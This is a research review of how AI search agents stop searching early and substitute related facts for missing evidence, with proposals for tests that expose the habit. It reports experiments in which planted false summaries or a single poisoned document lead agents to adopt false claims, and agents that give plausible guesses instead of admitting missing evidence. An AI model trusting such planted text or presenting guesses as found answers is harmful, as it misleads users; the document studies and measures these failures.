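Errors in a summary would matter less if agents questioned them. To test whether they do, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the summaries given to 14 models in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. Each model had to summarise three named documents using a sub-agent, a second model that could do the reading for it. The sub-agent returned five sentences about each document and never the text itself. In one version, the researchers replaced a main claim with a false one. For example, in the summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, the false claim was that the Transformer used convolution instead of attention.

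On average, the models repeated the false claim in 40.1% of cases, from 22.5% for Gemma-4-31B to 61.4% for the smaller Gemma-4-12B. When the researchers left the true claims in place and added a false one, the average was 27.3%. Models were more likely to repeat errors about papers published after their training data ended, about which they had less knowledge of their own to compare with the summary. They would also have little knowledge of a small institute like Veldmaat to compare with a summary.

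When the models used a sub-agent's report to answer specific questions about long documents, they adopted the planted error much more often, in 94.7% of cases. This task is closer to a search agent's because a single claim in the report determines the answer.

These figures measure how agents respond to false summaries, not how often summaries are false. The planted errors also differ from the error in the Veldmaat trace, where "Location: Netherlands" is true and the agent goes wrong by adding a city. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether agents notice when a summary is less specific than the question requires.

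They did test whether instructions help, using six of the models. Telling the models to compare a tool's output with their own knowledge lowered the adoption of false claims in the summarising task from 39.0% to 29.3%, but accuracy with correct summaries also fell, from 68.1% to 63.7%. Telling them to verify conflicting information with further tool calls lowered adoption only to 35.2%, but did not reduce accuracy.

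Comparing the summary with the model's memory would help little with the Veldmaat question, because nothing in that memory conflicts with "Location: Netherlands". Further tool calls are more promising for this question than in the experiment, where the models had no access to the original documents. A search agent can usually reopen the page with a narrower goal, such as "find the street address and city of the office, or report that the page gives none".

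## When search agents stop looking and commit to an answer

A search agent will reopen a page only if it judges that something is still missing. It makes this judgement at every step, when it must either call another tool or write its answer. It should check whether the evidence rules out every answer but one, but it is much easier to check whether it has an answer of the right type. The answer to the Veldmaat question must be a city, and Amsterdam is a city, so an agent that has Amsterdam as a candidate no longer has an obvious gap to fill. An agent with no candidate would probably have kept looking.

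An agent can also mistake a related fact for the one it needs in the middle of a search. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, give the example "Who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper The North Star?" The publisher was Frederick Douglass. An agent may settle on William Cooper Nell, who only wrote for the paper. It then stops looking for the publisher and uses up its remaining searches on Nell's marriage.

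### Six causes of failure

The most detailed evidence on these decisions comes from SearchAuditBench, the collection of 1,243 failed trajectories that Liang and colleagues published in August 2026. They ran eight open-weight models (which anyone can download) on questions from five tests of difficult web search. Four were large general models, such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6, and four were smaller models trained for research. All eight had the same search and visit tools. The team excluded the leading closed models because it needed to read each model's reasoning.

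The eight models produced 3,288 answers, and an automatic grader marked 1,674 of them as wrong. Annotators discarded 431 of these, for instance because the answer was acceptable after all or because several errors contributed equally. For each remaining answer, an annotator marked the decisive error, which is the earliest decision that led the agent to its wrong answer, and chose one of six causes. Only one person labelled each case, so we don't know how often two annotators would have agreed.

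The last column of the table shows how each cause could produce a wrong answer to the Veldmaat question. That column is not from the study.

| Cause | What the agent does | Share of failures | Possible Veldmaat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate mismanagement | Fails to compare or update the answers it is considering | 27.2% | Settles on Amsterdam, then finds the Utrecht address and does not switch |
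| Search coverage gap | Never looks for or opens the key evidence | 22.8% | Never opens the contact page |
| Constraint neglect | Accepts an answer that conflicts with a condition in the question | 19.1% | Gives an Amsterdam address that the page marks as former |
| Unverified source reliance | Trusts a source without checking it or reading the original | 16.5% | Takes "Amsterdam" from a search snippet without opening the page |
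| Entity-relation misbinding | Attaches a relevant fact to the wrong entity, relation, time or answer slot | 11.3% | Gives the city of the foundation that funds the institute |
| Unsupported answer | Answers without evidence, and no other cause explains it | 3.0% | Searches thoroughly, finds no address and guesses Amsterdam |

In 77% of the failures, the main problem was how the agent handled what it had found, rather than a failure to look for the key evidence. That share may be somewhat too high for search in general, because annotators discarded cases where the search engine returned nothing or the relevant pages would not open.

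### Settling on an answer before stopping

In SearchAuditBench, agents usually went on to call another tool after the decisive error instead of immediately writing down a plausible answer. Only 210 of the decisive errors, or 17%, were in the final answer. Agents made a mean of 16.7 further tool calls after the decisive error, and these made up 45% of all calls in the collection.

One question asked for the surname of a person who had an economics degree, had been mocked online as ugly and had a spouse born in the United States. Kimi-K2.6 saw a crossword-site snippet that mentioned a South Sudanese economist. It put those words into its next searches, soon reached Peter Biar Ajak, and then searched for his name with the remaining clues. The correct surname was Chikwe. The agent made the decisive error in the fifth of the trajectory's 37 messages, and mostly used its later searches to look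 for support for a choice it had already made.

In 25.0% of the failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in text the agent had retrieved, and in 83% of these cases it was there by the time of the decisive error. The agent may not have had sufficient evidence in all of these cases, since a simple text match would count a page that mentions "Utrecht" only in a staff member's list of degrees. Still, the answer appeared in the retrieved text in 36% of failures from candidate mismanagement and only 12% of those from search coverage gaps, as one would expect if many of the matches were real evidence that the agent failed to use.

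Agents that search more seem to make different kinds of errors. The median number of tool calls in a failed run ranged from 5 to 75 across the eight agents. Coverage gaps caused 29–33% of failures for the agents that searched least and 16–19% for those that searched most (a correlation of −0.88). The agents that searched most failed more often by mishandling candidates or accepting an answer that broke a condition. This evidence is at most suggestive, because there were only eight agents and they also differ in size and training. But it fits the Veldmaat case, in which more searches for "Veldmaat Institute Amsterdam" would not help an agent that had already committed to an answer.

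### Why 11.3% is not the rate of proxy answers

Entity-relation misbinding is the category closest to answering from a related fact. Its 11.3% share doesn't measure how often that error occurs, because the category includes other confusions and leaves out some proxies.

One question asked for the smallest cube number that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two different ways. No such number exists, because Fermat's Last Theorem rules out any cube that is the sum of two positive cubes. The agent, OpenResearcher, found 1729, the smallest number of any kind that is the sum of two positive cubes in two ways. It noted that 1729 is not a cube, but reasoned that quiz writers often use "cube number" loosely, and answered 1729. This was clearly a true answer to a related question, but the annotator labelled it constraint neglect rather than a proxy.

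The sample also contains only failures, so it leaves out cases where a proxy happened to give the right answer. The 141 cases of misbinding are 4.3% of the 3,288 answers, but this isn't a reliable rate either, since some of the 431 discarded cases may also have involved misbinding. Most of the questions are puzzles with several clues, which are harder than asking for an institute's city and give an agent more facts to mix up.

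Zhan and colleagues studied five deep-research agents and estimated the share of a question's conditions that none of the agent's actions addressed. The share ranged from 4% for OpenAI's agent to 28% for Salesforce's. The study's tasks tend to provoke failures, so ordinary questions would probably give lower figures.

### Answering before the evidence is good

To find out how often agents answer too early, researchers need to know what evidence an agent had when it answered. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, built a test called SeekBench for this purpose. They give each set of search results two labels, each worth 0 or 1, and add them:

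E = C + Q

C is 1 if the results are clear, meaning easy to interpret and about one subject. Q is 1 if they contain enough information to answer the question. The evidence is good if E is 2, partial if E is 1 and poor if E is 0. A page with only the word "Dutch" would be partial evidence for the institute's city, because it is clear but insufficient.

Three experts labelled 190 trajectories to develop the method. GPT-4.1-mini, whose labels agreed substantially with theirs, then labelled 28,493 trajectories from seven sets of factual questions. All the agents used the same small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, as released, with worked examples in the prompt, or after reinforcement learning.

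| Agent | Answered without ever reaching good evidence | Reached good evidence but gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| With worked examples | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| DeepResearcher (trained) | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| ReSearch (trained) | 40.6% | 4.7% |
| ASearcher (trained) | 34.3% | 4.4% |
| Search-R1 (trained) | 22.6% | 18.7% |

Across the four trained agents, 35.3% of trajectories ended in an answer without good evidence. Training helped, but Search-R1, which gave the fewest premature answers, also most often failed to answer when it had good evidence.

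In a separate analysis of when the trained agents answer, Shao and colleagues also report premature answers in 76.5% of trajectories, much higher than the 35.3% figure. They describe both figures in similar terms and don't explain the difference. The 35.3% figure is the better one to use because it has an explicit definition and a breakdown by agent.

Even that figure may underestimate how many answers had insufficient evidence. The labels are based on whether the results answer the agent's search query, not the user's question. If an agent searched for "Veldmaat Institute country" and found the word "Dutch", the results could count as good evidence even though the user had asked for a city. This may partly explain why the trained agents were right only 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence. Without supporting evidence, they were right 8.4% of the time.

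Qwen-2.5-7B is far behind current models, so these rates are unlikely to apply to them. The closest evidence on newer models comes from a different task. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on updating software documentation. Given a software project and either a code change or a report of a gap in the documentation, the agents had to decide whether the documentation needed an update and, if so, write it. In 33.1% of 1,267 submissions, the agent missed decisive evidence and made plausible assumptions instead. In 30.1%, it stopped after finding the first plausible place to edit and left other affected pages out of date. Only 6.1% of submissions contained fabricated content.

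These agents were editing documents and had no web access, so the percentages don't apply to questions like the one about Veldmaat. But they suggest that better models still fill gaps with likely guesses, and that this is more common than outright invention.

### Making the agent name what is missing

One remedy is to make the agent name what is missing before it can keep searching. *How Harnesses Reshape Agentic Search* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system with such a check, called H-Search. After each round of searching, the agent selects useful documents and judges whether they are sufficient. It can continue only if it names one concrete missing fact or document, or writes a search query aimed at the gap. If it can cite only a need for "more detail" or "better evidence", its instructions are to finish.

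For the Veldmaat question, an agent that has only the word "Dutch" could easily name the missing fact, "the city of the institute's office". The check should therefore help if the agent notices that this fact is missing. An agent that treats "Dutch" as good evidence for Amsterdam will find nothing missing, so the check won't stop it from answering.

The published results don't show how well the check works. Wang and colleagues measured recall, the share of the necessary documents that the agent found, but not whether answers based on them were correct. Average recall over five sets of questions was 76.3%, and it fell to 74.0% when they removed all the rules that limit which actions the agent can take at each step. The sufficiency check is only one of these rules, so its own contribution is unknown. Removing the organised record of the search lowered recall far more, to 46.7%.

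Training raised recall from 76.3% to 79.8%. During training, a second copy of the model had access to information about which documents were still missing and whether it was safe to finish, and the agent learned to imitate the copy's choices. The check requires an extra model call each time the agent judges its evidence. Wang and colleagues don't report the added token use or cost.

Wei and colleagues built a system that applies a similar idea to each part of a question, and they did measure its answers. The system keeps a list of sub-questions, such as who the publisher was and whom that person married. The agent searches for one open sub-question at a time, records the passages that settle it, and may give a full answer only when none are open. The comparison system uses the same search engine, documents and model (GPT-4o-mini).

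On 1,000 multi-step questions, wrong answers for which the agent had never retrieved a necessary passage fell from 382 to 234, but total wrong answers fell only from 551 to 533. Errors made after retrieval, including closing an item too early, rose from 9% to 26% of failures, and abstentions rose from 7% to 13%. Some of the increase in early closures comes from how they were measured, because only the system with the list records when the agent considers an item settled.

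Wei and colleagues also report that accuracy on these questions rose from 44.9% to 50.2%. The higher figure would mean about 498 wrong answers, not 533, and they don't explain the discrepancy. By either count, the list did more to make the agent search for missing evidence than to help it recognise when it had enough. The cost per question rose from $0.0034 to $0.0064. On another set of questions, accuracy rose from 59.8% to 74.3% with almost no change in the amount of text retrieved.

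An open checklist item for "city of the institute's office" would keep the agent searching after it had found the word "Dutch". But the same model decides when to close the item, and it may do so by accepting Amsterdam without finding where the office is.

### A second agent that attacks the answer

*FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate agent to challenge candidate answers. A Searcher looks for evidence and proposes answers. At intervals, it passes each candidate to a Falsifier, which has its own context and searches for evidence against it. The Falsifier returns a verdict of "reject", "survive" or "uncertain" and suggests further searches. The Searcher then revises its notes and continues.

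The Falsifier's instructions cover errors much like these. It must look for a "wrong answer field" and "nearby entity drift", and reject a related person, institution or event if the question asks for something else. A candidate can survive only if it has direct support for the main conditions, not just because there is no evidence against it.

In one example, the Searcher had to identify who wrote an article and proposed Mark Eveleigh, whose name was strongly associated with the topic. The Falsifier pointed out that the author's surname should be hyphenated and that Eveleigh's biographies didn't mention a career in law. It suggested searching for those details together, and the Searcher found Ishay Govender-Ypma.

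The Veldmaat question has no such clues, so the Falsifier might find nothing that contradicts Amsterdam. The requirement for direct support should still lead to an "uncertain" verdict, and the Searcher's instructions forbid finishing with an uncertain candidate unless later evidence resolves the doubt.

Both agents used Qwen3.5-4B, a small model. Without a Falsifier, the Searcher averaged 51.8 points over five tests. Adding an untrained Falsifier raised the average to 55.5, but more than half of this gain came from one test of collecting long lists of facts. The score on GAIA fell from 65.0 to 62.1. Training the Searcher to work with the Falsifier's reports raised the average to 64.7, while a version without the Falsifier scored 52.8. Dou and colleagues don't count how many of the corrected answers were proxies, so the improvement may come largely from correcting other errors.

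The trained system used a lot of searching for a question with a one-word answer, averaging about 80 turns, 64 searches and 8.7 million tokens. It could also discourage abstention. The final-answer part of the training reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so an honest "I found no city" would earn no more than the wrong answer "Amsterdam". The Falsifier is also told to attack "not found" answers by looking for a counterexample. This helps if the Utrecht address is somewhere on the web, but if it isn't, the agent has little reason to stop searching and say it doesn't know.

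### Repairing a failed search

Liang and colleagues developed SearchAuditor to diagnose failed searches. It uses three prompts to have a model examine the same trajectory in different ways. One prompt sets no procedure. Another has the model take each condition in the question and work backwards to the point where the agent accepted an answer without checking it against that condition. The third has the model go through the agent's decisions in order. Another call compares the three reports with the trajectory and chooses the decisive error and its cause. A final call writes instructions for correcting the search, such as which source to open or which candidate to reconsider.

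With GPT-5.5 doing the diagnosis, the system identified the exact step in 45% of SearchAuditBench cases and the correct cause in 55%. In only 32% of cases, it got the cause and the approximate step right and also wrote a repair that met every requirement.

Even so, the repairs were useful. The team ran two agents on LiveBrowseComp, a set of 335 questions about recent facts, and tried several ways to correct the runs that had ended in a wrong answer. One was a plain retry, which started again from the question. The other methods returned to the step diagnosed as the error and added a message.

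| Treatment of the failed runs | Kimi-K2.6, final accuracy | Quest-35B, final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 9.0% |
| Plain retry | 40.0% | 13.4% |
| Advice to reconsider carefully | 37.6% | 13.1% |
| Repair based on a single diagnosis | 36.7% | 12.2% |
| SearchAuditor's repair | 45.1% | 18.2% |

For Kimi-K2.6, SearchAuditor's repairs corrected 37 of 213 failed runs, and a plain retry corrected 20. General advice to reconsider, given at the same step as SearchAuditor's repair, corrected only 12. An agent that resumes a search still has the text that led it to the wrong answer, unlike one that starts again. A user who suspects that "Amsterdam" is a guess may therefore do better to ask again in a new conversation than to reply "Are you sure?"

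With GPT-5.5, the diagnosis took an average of five model calls, about 276,000 input tokens and three and a half minutes per trajectory before the agent resumed its search. The comparison allowed only one plain retry, though the money spent on diagnosis might have paid for more.

A larger problem for everyday use is that SearchAuditor was given only failed runs and told that they had failed, whereas a user who has just read "Amsterdam" doesn't know whether it is wrong. If the system assumed that every answer contained an error, it might also lead the agent to abandon correct ones. Liang and colleagues didn't test this on the 114 questions that Kimi-K2.6 had answered correctly. Huang and Deng's CounterRefine checked both correct and incorrect drafts, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 it made very few of the correct ones wrong.

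## How to build questions that expose the shortcut

A test that checks only final answers counts a lucky guess as a success. To measure the error, a researcher needs questions where the guess differs from the right answer and must control what the agent can read. Researchers have already tried most parts of such a test separately.

### What an ordinary score hides

Suppose an agent finds direct evidence for a share *a* of the questions and answers those correctly. For the rest it gives the proxy, which is right in a share *c* of cases. Its accuracy is then

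accuracy = a + (1 − a) × c

If *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8, the agent scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, although it found the answer only half the time. An agent that finds nine answers in ten and says "I don't know" to the rest gets the same score.

To identify agents that rely on the proxy, an evaluator can split the questions into matching items, where the proxy happens to be right, and diverging items, where it is wrong. If the proxy is the capital city, a matching item is about an organisation in the capital and a diverging item is about one elsewhere.

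| Agent | All items | Matching items | Diverging items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds half the answers, otherwise names the capital | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| Finds nine in ten, otherwise abstains | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A gap between the last two columns is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the agent used the capital as a proxy. An agent that never guesses would also show a 20-point gap if it found 70% of the addresses in capitals and 50% of those elsewhere. A safer measure is the proxy rate, which is the share of diverging items on which the agent names the capital.

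Test designers met the same problem before search agents existed. In DROP, a reading test about numbers, the most frequent answer to questions that began "How many" was 2, so a program could gain points by answering 2 without reading the text. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that experts make small changes to a test question that alter the right answer. In one example, an astronaut followed a normal career progression "once she was picked" by NASA. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of the two events and leaves almost every other word in place, so a program that used a shortcut to answer the first version correctly gets the second wrong.

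A model passes a contrast set only if it answers every version of the question correctly. Gardner and colleagues call this consistency. They built contrast sets for ten tests, and 1,000 examples took about one person-week to write. The models of the time scored up to 25% lower on these sets than on the original questions.

The same edit works for locations. If a page gives the Veldmaat Institute's address as Utrecht, changing that word to "Amsterdam" turns a diverging item into a matching one. An agent that always names the capital gets one version right and the other wrong, so its accuracy across pairs is 50% and its consistency is zero.

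### Choosing the organisations

Changing an address is safe only for an invented organisation in a closed collection of pages. With real organisations, a researcher needs some in the capital and some outside it, and the two groups should be equally well known. Otherwise, accuracy may differ between the groups only because famous institutes have better websites.

One way to build such questions is to list the research institutes in a country, record the type and fame of each, and pair every institute outside the capital with a similar one inside it. Page views and the number of websites that mention an institute are rough measures of fame. Hu and colleagues used similar measures for the scientists in TrapQA.

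The list should include countries such as Nigeria and Brazil, where the capital isn't the largest city. For a Nigerian charity in Kano, the wrong answer "Abuja" would suggest that the model substitutes the capital, while the wrong answer "Lagos" would suggest that it substitutes the largest city. A question about the Netherlands can't distinguish these habits, because Amsterdam is both the capital and the largest city.

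Famous exceptions such as Germany's constitutional court in Karlsruhe make poor test items because models know them from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), the source of the questions Liang and colleagues used to test their repairs, measured how many BrowseComp questions six models could answer with all search tools switched off. The models solved between 20.4% and 44.5% of the questions, where a question counted as solved if at least one of four attempts was right.

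The researchers then wrote 335 new questions, each of which depends on a fact from the previous 90 days. They left out questions about globally prominent events and any whose answer might change within the 90 days, such as a film's total earnings. Without search, every model they tested solved fewer than 2% of these questions. With search, they scored 28–43%, compared with 51–77% on BrowseComp. The new questions don't seem to be inherently harder, because people solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions.

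For a location test, an institute founded in the past few months would serve the same purpose. One that has just moved is less suitable, because old pages still give its former address, and an agent that repeats it is using outdated information rather than substituting the capital. Even a new institute may work only for a while, since a model trained next year may have read about it.

If an institute was founded recently, its location is absent from the model's memory. Every model can still recall that Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands, and the test depends on this. A check without search is therefore informative only for diverging items, because on matching items a model with no information about the institute can still be right by guessing the capital.

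A model can't have memorised facts about an invented organisation. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant for scientists, includes a set of questions about papers that don't exist. Any publication identifier the system returns for one of them must be fabricated, so no person has to judge the answer. But an invented institute can't have a page on the live web, and an agent with open web access may work out that the institute isn't real.

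### Shortcuts in the question

Even a question with an obscure answer can have an easier route to it than its writer intended. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes four such routes, which matter for its goal of writing puzzles that force search agents to do long searches during training.

| Shortcut risk | What makes the question easier |
|---|---|
| Evidence co-coverage | One search result supports several clues at once |
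| Single-clue selectivity | One clue is enough to identify the answer, or nearly so |
| Exposed constants | The question contains a name, number or phrase that the agent can paste into a search |
| Prior-knowledge binding | The model links the clues to an answer before it has retrieved any support |

The last of these is the most relevant to capitals. In Deng and colleagues' example, the question asks for the name of a legendary queen. It describes a coastal town with historical links to a Roman conqueror, who later crossed a boundary river in defiance of the republic, leading to a naval battle and the queen's death. Before its first search, the model proposed Cleopatra and connected the clues to Caesar and the battle of Actium. Its later query included her name, so the page it took as confirmation came from a search for the answer it had already proposed.

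The main difference is that these shortcuts lead to the right answer, as with Cleopatra, while the shortcut to Amsterdam leads to a wrong one. Deng and colleagues wanted to stop agents from reaching correct answers with too little work. A question can avoid all four risks and still be a matching item, where guessing the capital gives the right answer. Some of their remedies also don't suit questions about location. They hide names and replace exact dates with vague ones, but a question about an institute's office has to name the institute.

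Their way of detecting the problem does carry over. For each successful search, they check whether the right answer appears first in the model's own text or in something it retrieved:

answer before evidence = 1 if the model names the answer before any retrieved text does, otherwise 0

Successful runs on OpenSeeker, an older set of training questions, took an average of 50.2 searches, but the answer first appeared after an average of only 2.5 rounds. In 20% of those runs, the model named the answer before it appeared on any page. When the team removed the safeguards from its own questions one after another, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 92.0%, and the share of answers the model named before seeing the evidence rose from 12.7% to 26.1%.

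In a location test, a researcher can record where the wrong answer, such as "Amsterdam", first appears. If it appears first in the model's reasoning and then in its queries, it probably came from the model's memory. If it first appears in a retrieved page about a conference, it probably came from that page. The record is incomplete because a model may be biased towards a city without writing it down.

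### Wording the question

The question should leave no doubt about the target fact. For example, "In which city does the Veldmaat Institute have its head office on 1 December 2026?" specifies the subject, relation, time and level of detail. The question shouldn't call Veldmaat "the Dutch institute", because that would give the clue whose effect the test is meant to measure.

Precise wording also helps ensure that only one answer is correct. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots about BBC stories no more than about a day old. They classed 490 of the 1,497 errors as "source divergence", meaning that the chatbot found a relevant source whose details differed from those in the BBC article. For example, the BBC's Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, while English-language reports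 with a different scope and date gave 10–12%. In some source-divergence errors, the chatbot clearly gave a neighbouring fact, such as a figure for crude oil imports instead of total imports. In others, a reader might reasonably defend both answers.

The agent should also answer in its own words rather than choose from a list. When Suzgun and colleagues asked chatbots one day's questions both ways, the chatbots got 86.9% right with five options and about 70–71% without them. If the options included both Utrecht and Amsterdam, the agent would see that Utrecht is a candidate, which it might never have considered otherwise.

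### Four sets of pages

The researcher then varies what the agent can read. Suppose the collection contains the sentences "Our head office is in Utrecht" and "Veldmaat is a Dutch institute for soil research". The researcher can delete the first, shorten the second to "Veldmaat is an institute for soil research", do both, or leave both unchanged, which gives four versions of the collection for each question.

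| Address | Word "Dutch" | Right response | What the answer "Amsterdam" suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Utrecht | The agent missed the address, or the link from "Dutch" to Amsterdam outweighed it |
| Present | Removed | Utrecht | The agent missed the address and guessed from memory or from another clue |
| Removed | Present | The evidence doesn't establish the city | The agent probably turned the nationality into a city |
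| Removed | Removed | The evidence doesn't establish the city | The agent guessed from the institute's name or from a clue that the researcher overlooked |

Other wrong replies are informative too. An agent that answers "I don't know" when the address is present either searched badly or was too cautious. If it answers "Utrecht" when the address is missing, either the model already knew the city or the researcher failed to delete every mention of it.

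Comparing the last two rows shows how many errors the page triggers and how many occur without it. Suppose an agent names the capital for 60 of 200 diverging items (30%) when the nationality is on the page and for 10 (5%) when it isn't. The nationality then accounts for about 25 percentage points of the error rate, though the city itself would still come from the model's memory.

Two further versions can test this explanation. If the agent is taking the city from the nationality, replacing "Dutch" with "Kenyan" should change its answer from Amsterdam to Nairobi. Adding a true sentence about a conference the institute held in Amsterdam would show how much more often the agent errs when it can copy the city from the page.

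The test works only if the deletions are complete. A city may remain in a footer, a staff biography or a map caption, and a telephone code or a web address ending in ".nl" can reveal the country. *MuninAI* describes a useful safeguard for a test that gives a system the same questions twice, once with the full library and once with a copy missing 49 source papers. Before each run, a check confirms that those papers are present in the full library and absent from the copy, because a paper left in the copy by accident makes an unanswerable question answerable.

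The collection also needs other pages, or the agent will find the right one too easily. *RIVO* (2026) describes how to choose realistic ones. For each part of a question, a retriever finds the ten highest-ranked documents, and the researchers remove those that human checkers have found to support the answer. The rest resemble the question but don't answer it. In a location test, someone would still have to read them, since an unchecked page might contain the address.

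Existing collections could supply some of the material. BrowseComp-Plus, for example, has 830 questions and about 100,000 documents with human labels. According to *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), each question has an average of 6.1 documents labelled as relevant evidence, of which 2.9 are sufficient to derive the answer. Removing the sufficient documents and keeping the other relevant ones would leave an agent with real pages that contain many related facts. A researcher would have to check that the answer can't be derived by combining the remaining pages.

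Deleting a sentence can also change which pages the search tool returns, and so what the agent looks for next. To find out whether an error comes from searching or from reading, a researcher can put the relevant pages in the prompt and repeat the test.

### When the answer and a rival are both available

*DRNOISE* (2026) is the closest published precedent for this design. It has 100 tasks, each with two versions of a document collection that differ by a single document. In one task, the agent has to find the supplier that held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document names the supplier outright, but two separate sets of records lead to Brindle Components. The second version adds a short trade review that wrongly names Orison Fabrication.

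Adding this one false document cut accuracy from 96.3% to 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 81.7% to 15.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 88.7% to 1.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The question and the true records stayed the same within each pair, so the document was fairly clearly the cause. With the document present, DeepSeek gave the planted answer on 98.1% of the tasks it had solved without it. Agents often retrieved true records and still accepted the false claim.

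These rates would probably be much lower for the Veldmaat question with the address on the page. The false review states its answer in one sentence, while the agent has to work out the true answer from several records. In the Veldmaat question, the page states the true answer, "Utrecht", and the agent has to supply the wrong one, "Amsterdam". The planted document is also false, whereas the word "Dutch" is true. *DRNOISE* supports the method of changing one document at a time, but it doesn't estimate how often a true related fact misleads an agent.

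### When the answer is missing

*LiveBrowseComp* also reports a test in which six models searched BrowseComp-Plus after every document labeled as evidence had been deleted. On average, the models solved 6.2% of the questions, compared with 26.1% when they had no search tool. The paper attributes the difference to searching, which it says drew the agents away from correct answers they already had in memory.

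That is plausible, but the score counts only correct answers. An agent that remembered an answer, found no support for it and declined to give it would lose as many points as an agent that switched to a wrong one. Declining is the right response in the last two rows of the Veldmaat table, so a test has to record abstentions separately from errors.

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) started with 100 questions that all the leading models in their study answered correctly from a given passage. They then edited the question or the passage so that a careful reader should refuse to answer. Because the models could answer the original questions, any new failure probably comes from the edit. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, refused for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases where it should have refused, but in only 36.1% on a second set with several documents per question.

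One of the six types of edit used by Muhamed and colleagues is a "granularity mismatch", in which the passage has relevant information at the wrong level of detail. For example, a question asks for a city's average income and the passage gives two people's salaries. They describe this type as nearly unsolvable for the models, but part of that result comes from the scoring. A refusal counted only if the model chose the right code from a list, and models often chose "information missing" instead of "granularity mismatch". The result is therefore less alarming for the Dutch institute question than it sounds, because a model that replied that the city was missing would have served the user well.

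The study also shows why a test must include answerable questions. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Muhamed and colleagues therefore include edits that make a passage slightly less clear without removing the answer.

*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether search agents refuse to answer unanswerable questions. All 889 questions are unanswerable because the answer is unknown, the premise is false or necessary context is missing. The results are therefore relevant only to the table rows where the address is missing. The benchmark has no matching or diverging items and can't show whether an agent would answer when an answer was available.

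The best of ten models recognised the problem and declined for the right reason in 42.9% of cases. Search made nine of the ten worse. Qwen3.6-27B, for instance, fell from 34.4% to 16.2%. The questions most like the Veldmaat one are those with unknown answers, and the models succeeded on 11.0–27.4% of these. They still differ from the Veldmaat question, because the institute has an office and only the evidence is missing. The models also received no instruction to abstain when they lacked evidence. It would be sensible to include one in a location test.

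### Altering the question

A researcher who can't control what's on the web can change the question instead. In the second part of their study, Suzgun and colleagues made one subtle change to the facts in each news question and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". They gave each of four chatbots 100 of these questions.

One article attributed a figure of 53% to the Center for Progressive Reform, but the question asked for the Heritage Foundation's figure, which the article did not give. A chatbot that recognised the number would choose 53%. Another question asked about the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, but the article had described the nine victims. One of the options repeated that description word for word.

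Both are related facts about a different subject. The four chatbots answered 88–96% of ordinary questions correctly, but their accuracy on the altered ones ranged from 70% for Grok 4 to 19% for GPT-5. Random guessing would give about 17%.

Detecting a false premise and choosing the right answer were partly separate skills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out the false premise in 78% of cases but gave the correct final answer in only 46%. Grok pointed it out in 59% but had the highest accuracy. A test of abstention should therefore cover the reasoning as well as the final answer.

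The figures come from four days of English-language news and from models that their developers have since replaced. Some of the alterations were invented details rather than related facts. Suzgun and colleagues treat the results as suggestive.

The method adapts easily to locations. For example, one could ask "What is the street address of the Veldmaat Institute's Amsterdam office?" when the institute has no office there. An agent that gives the Utrecht address without comment has found the right page but ignored the mismatch. An agent that gives an Amsterdam street has found or invented evidence for the user's mistake. These questions measure something slightly different from the original one, because the user has suggested the wrong city.

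### How many questions

A proxy rate based on a few dozen questions is too uncertain to be of much use. If the agent names the capital on a share *p* of *n* diverging items, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With a rate of 10% and 200 items, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200) = 0.042, or about 4 percentage points. With 50 items the margin is about 8 points, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 800 items. Only diverging items count towards *n*. If a researcher picks organisations at random and 80% of them are in capitals, the researcher needs a list of about 1,000 to get 200 diverging items.

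The formula is unreliable for very low rates. If the agent never names the capital in 200 items, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is too small. The Wilson interval, which *MuninAI* uses for its accuracy scores, works better at these rates. For 200 items, it runs from 0% to 1.9% with no errors and from 6.6% to 14.9% with 20 errors.

Comparing two agents takes more data than measuring one. If each agent is tested on a different set of 200 items, a rate of 10% can barely be distinguished from one of 5%, because the margin of error on the difference is also about 5 points. Giving both agents the same items usually reduces that margin.

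Both formulas assume that the items are independent, but items from one country share a capital. A model with a strong link between "Dutch" and "Amsterdam" may get many Dutch items wrong together. A standard correction multiplies the margin by

√(1 + (m − 1) × r)

where *m* is the number of items per country and *r* is the correlation between them. If *r* is 0.1, then 200 items from 40 countries have a margin of about 5 points, while 200 items from two countries have one of nearly 14. Asking the same question ten times has a similar weakness. It shows how much one agent varies, but it adds no new institutes.

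With real organisations, 200 diverging and 200 matching items in four versions each require 1,600 runs. Invented organisations require only 1,200, because an invented institute in Utrecht is identical to one in Amsterdam once the researcher deletes the address. Diverging and matching items can therefore share the versions without an address.

### How the test can go wrong

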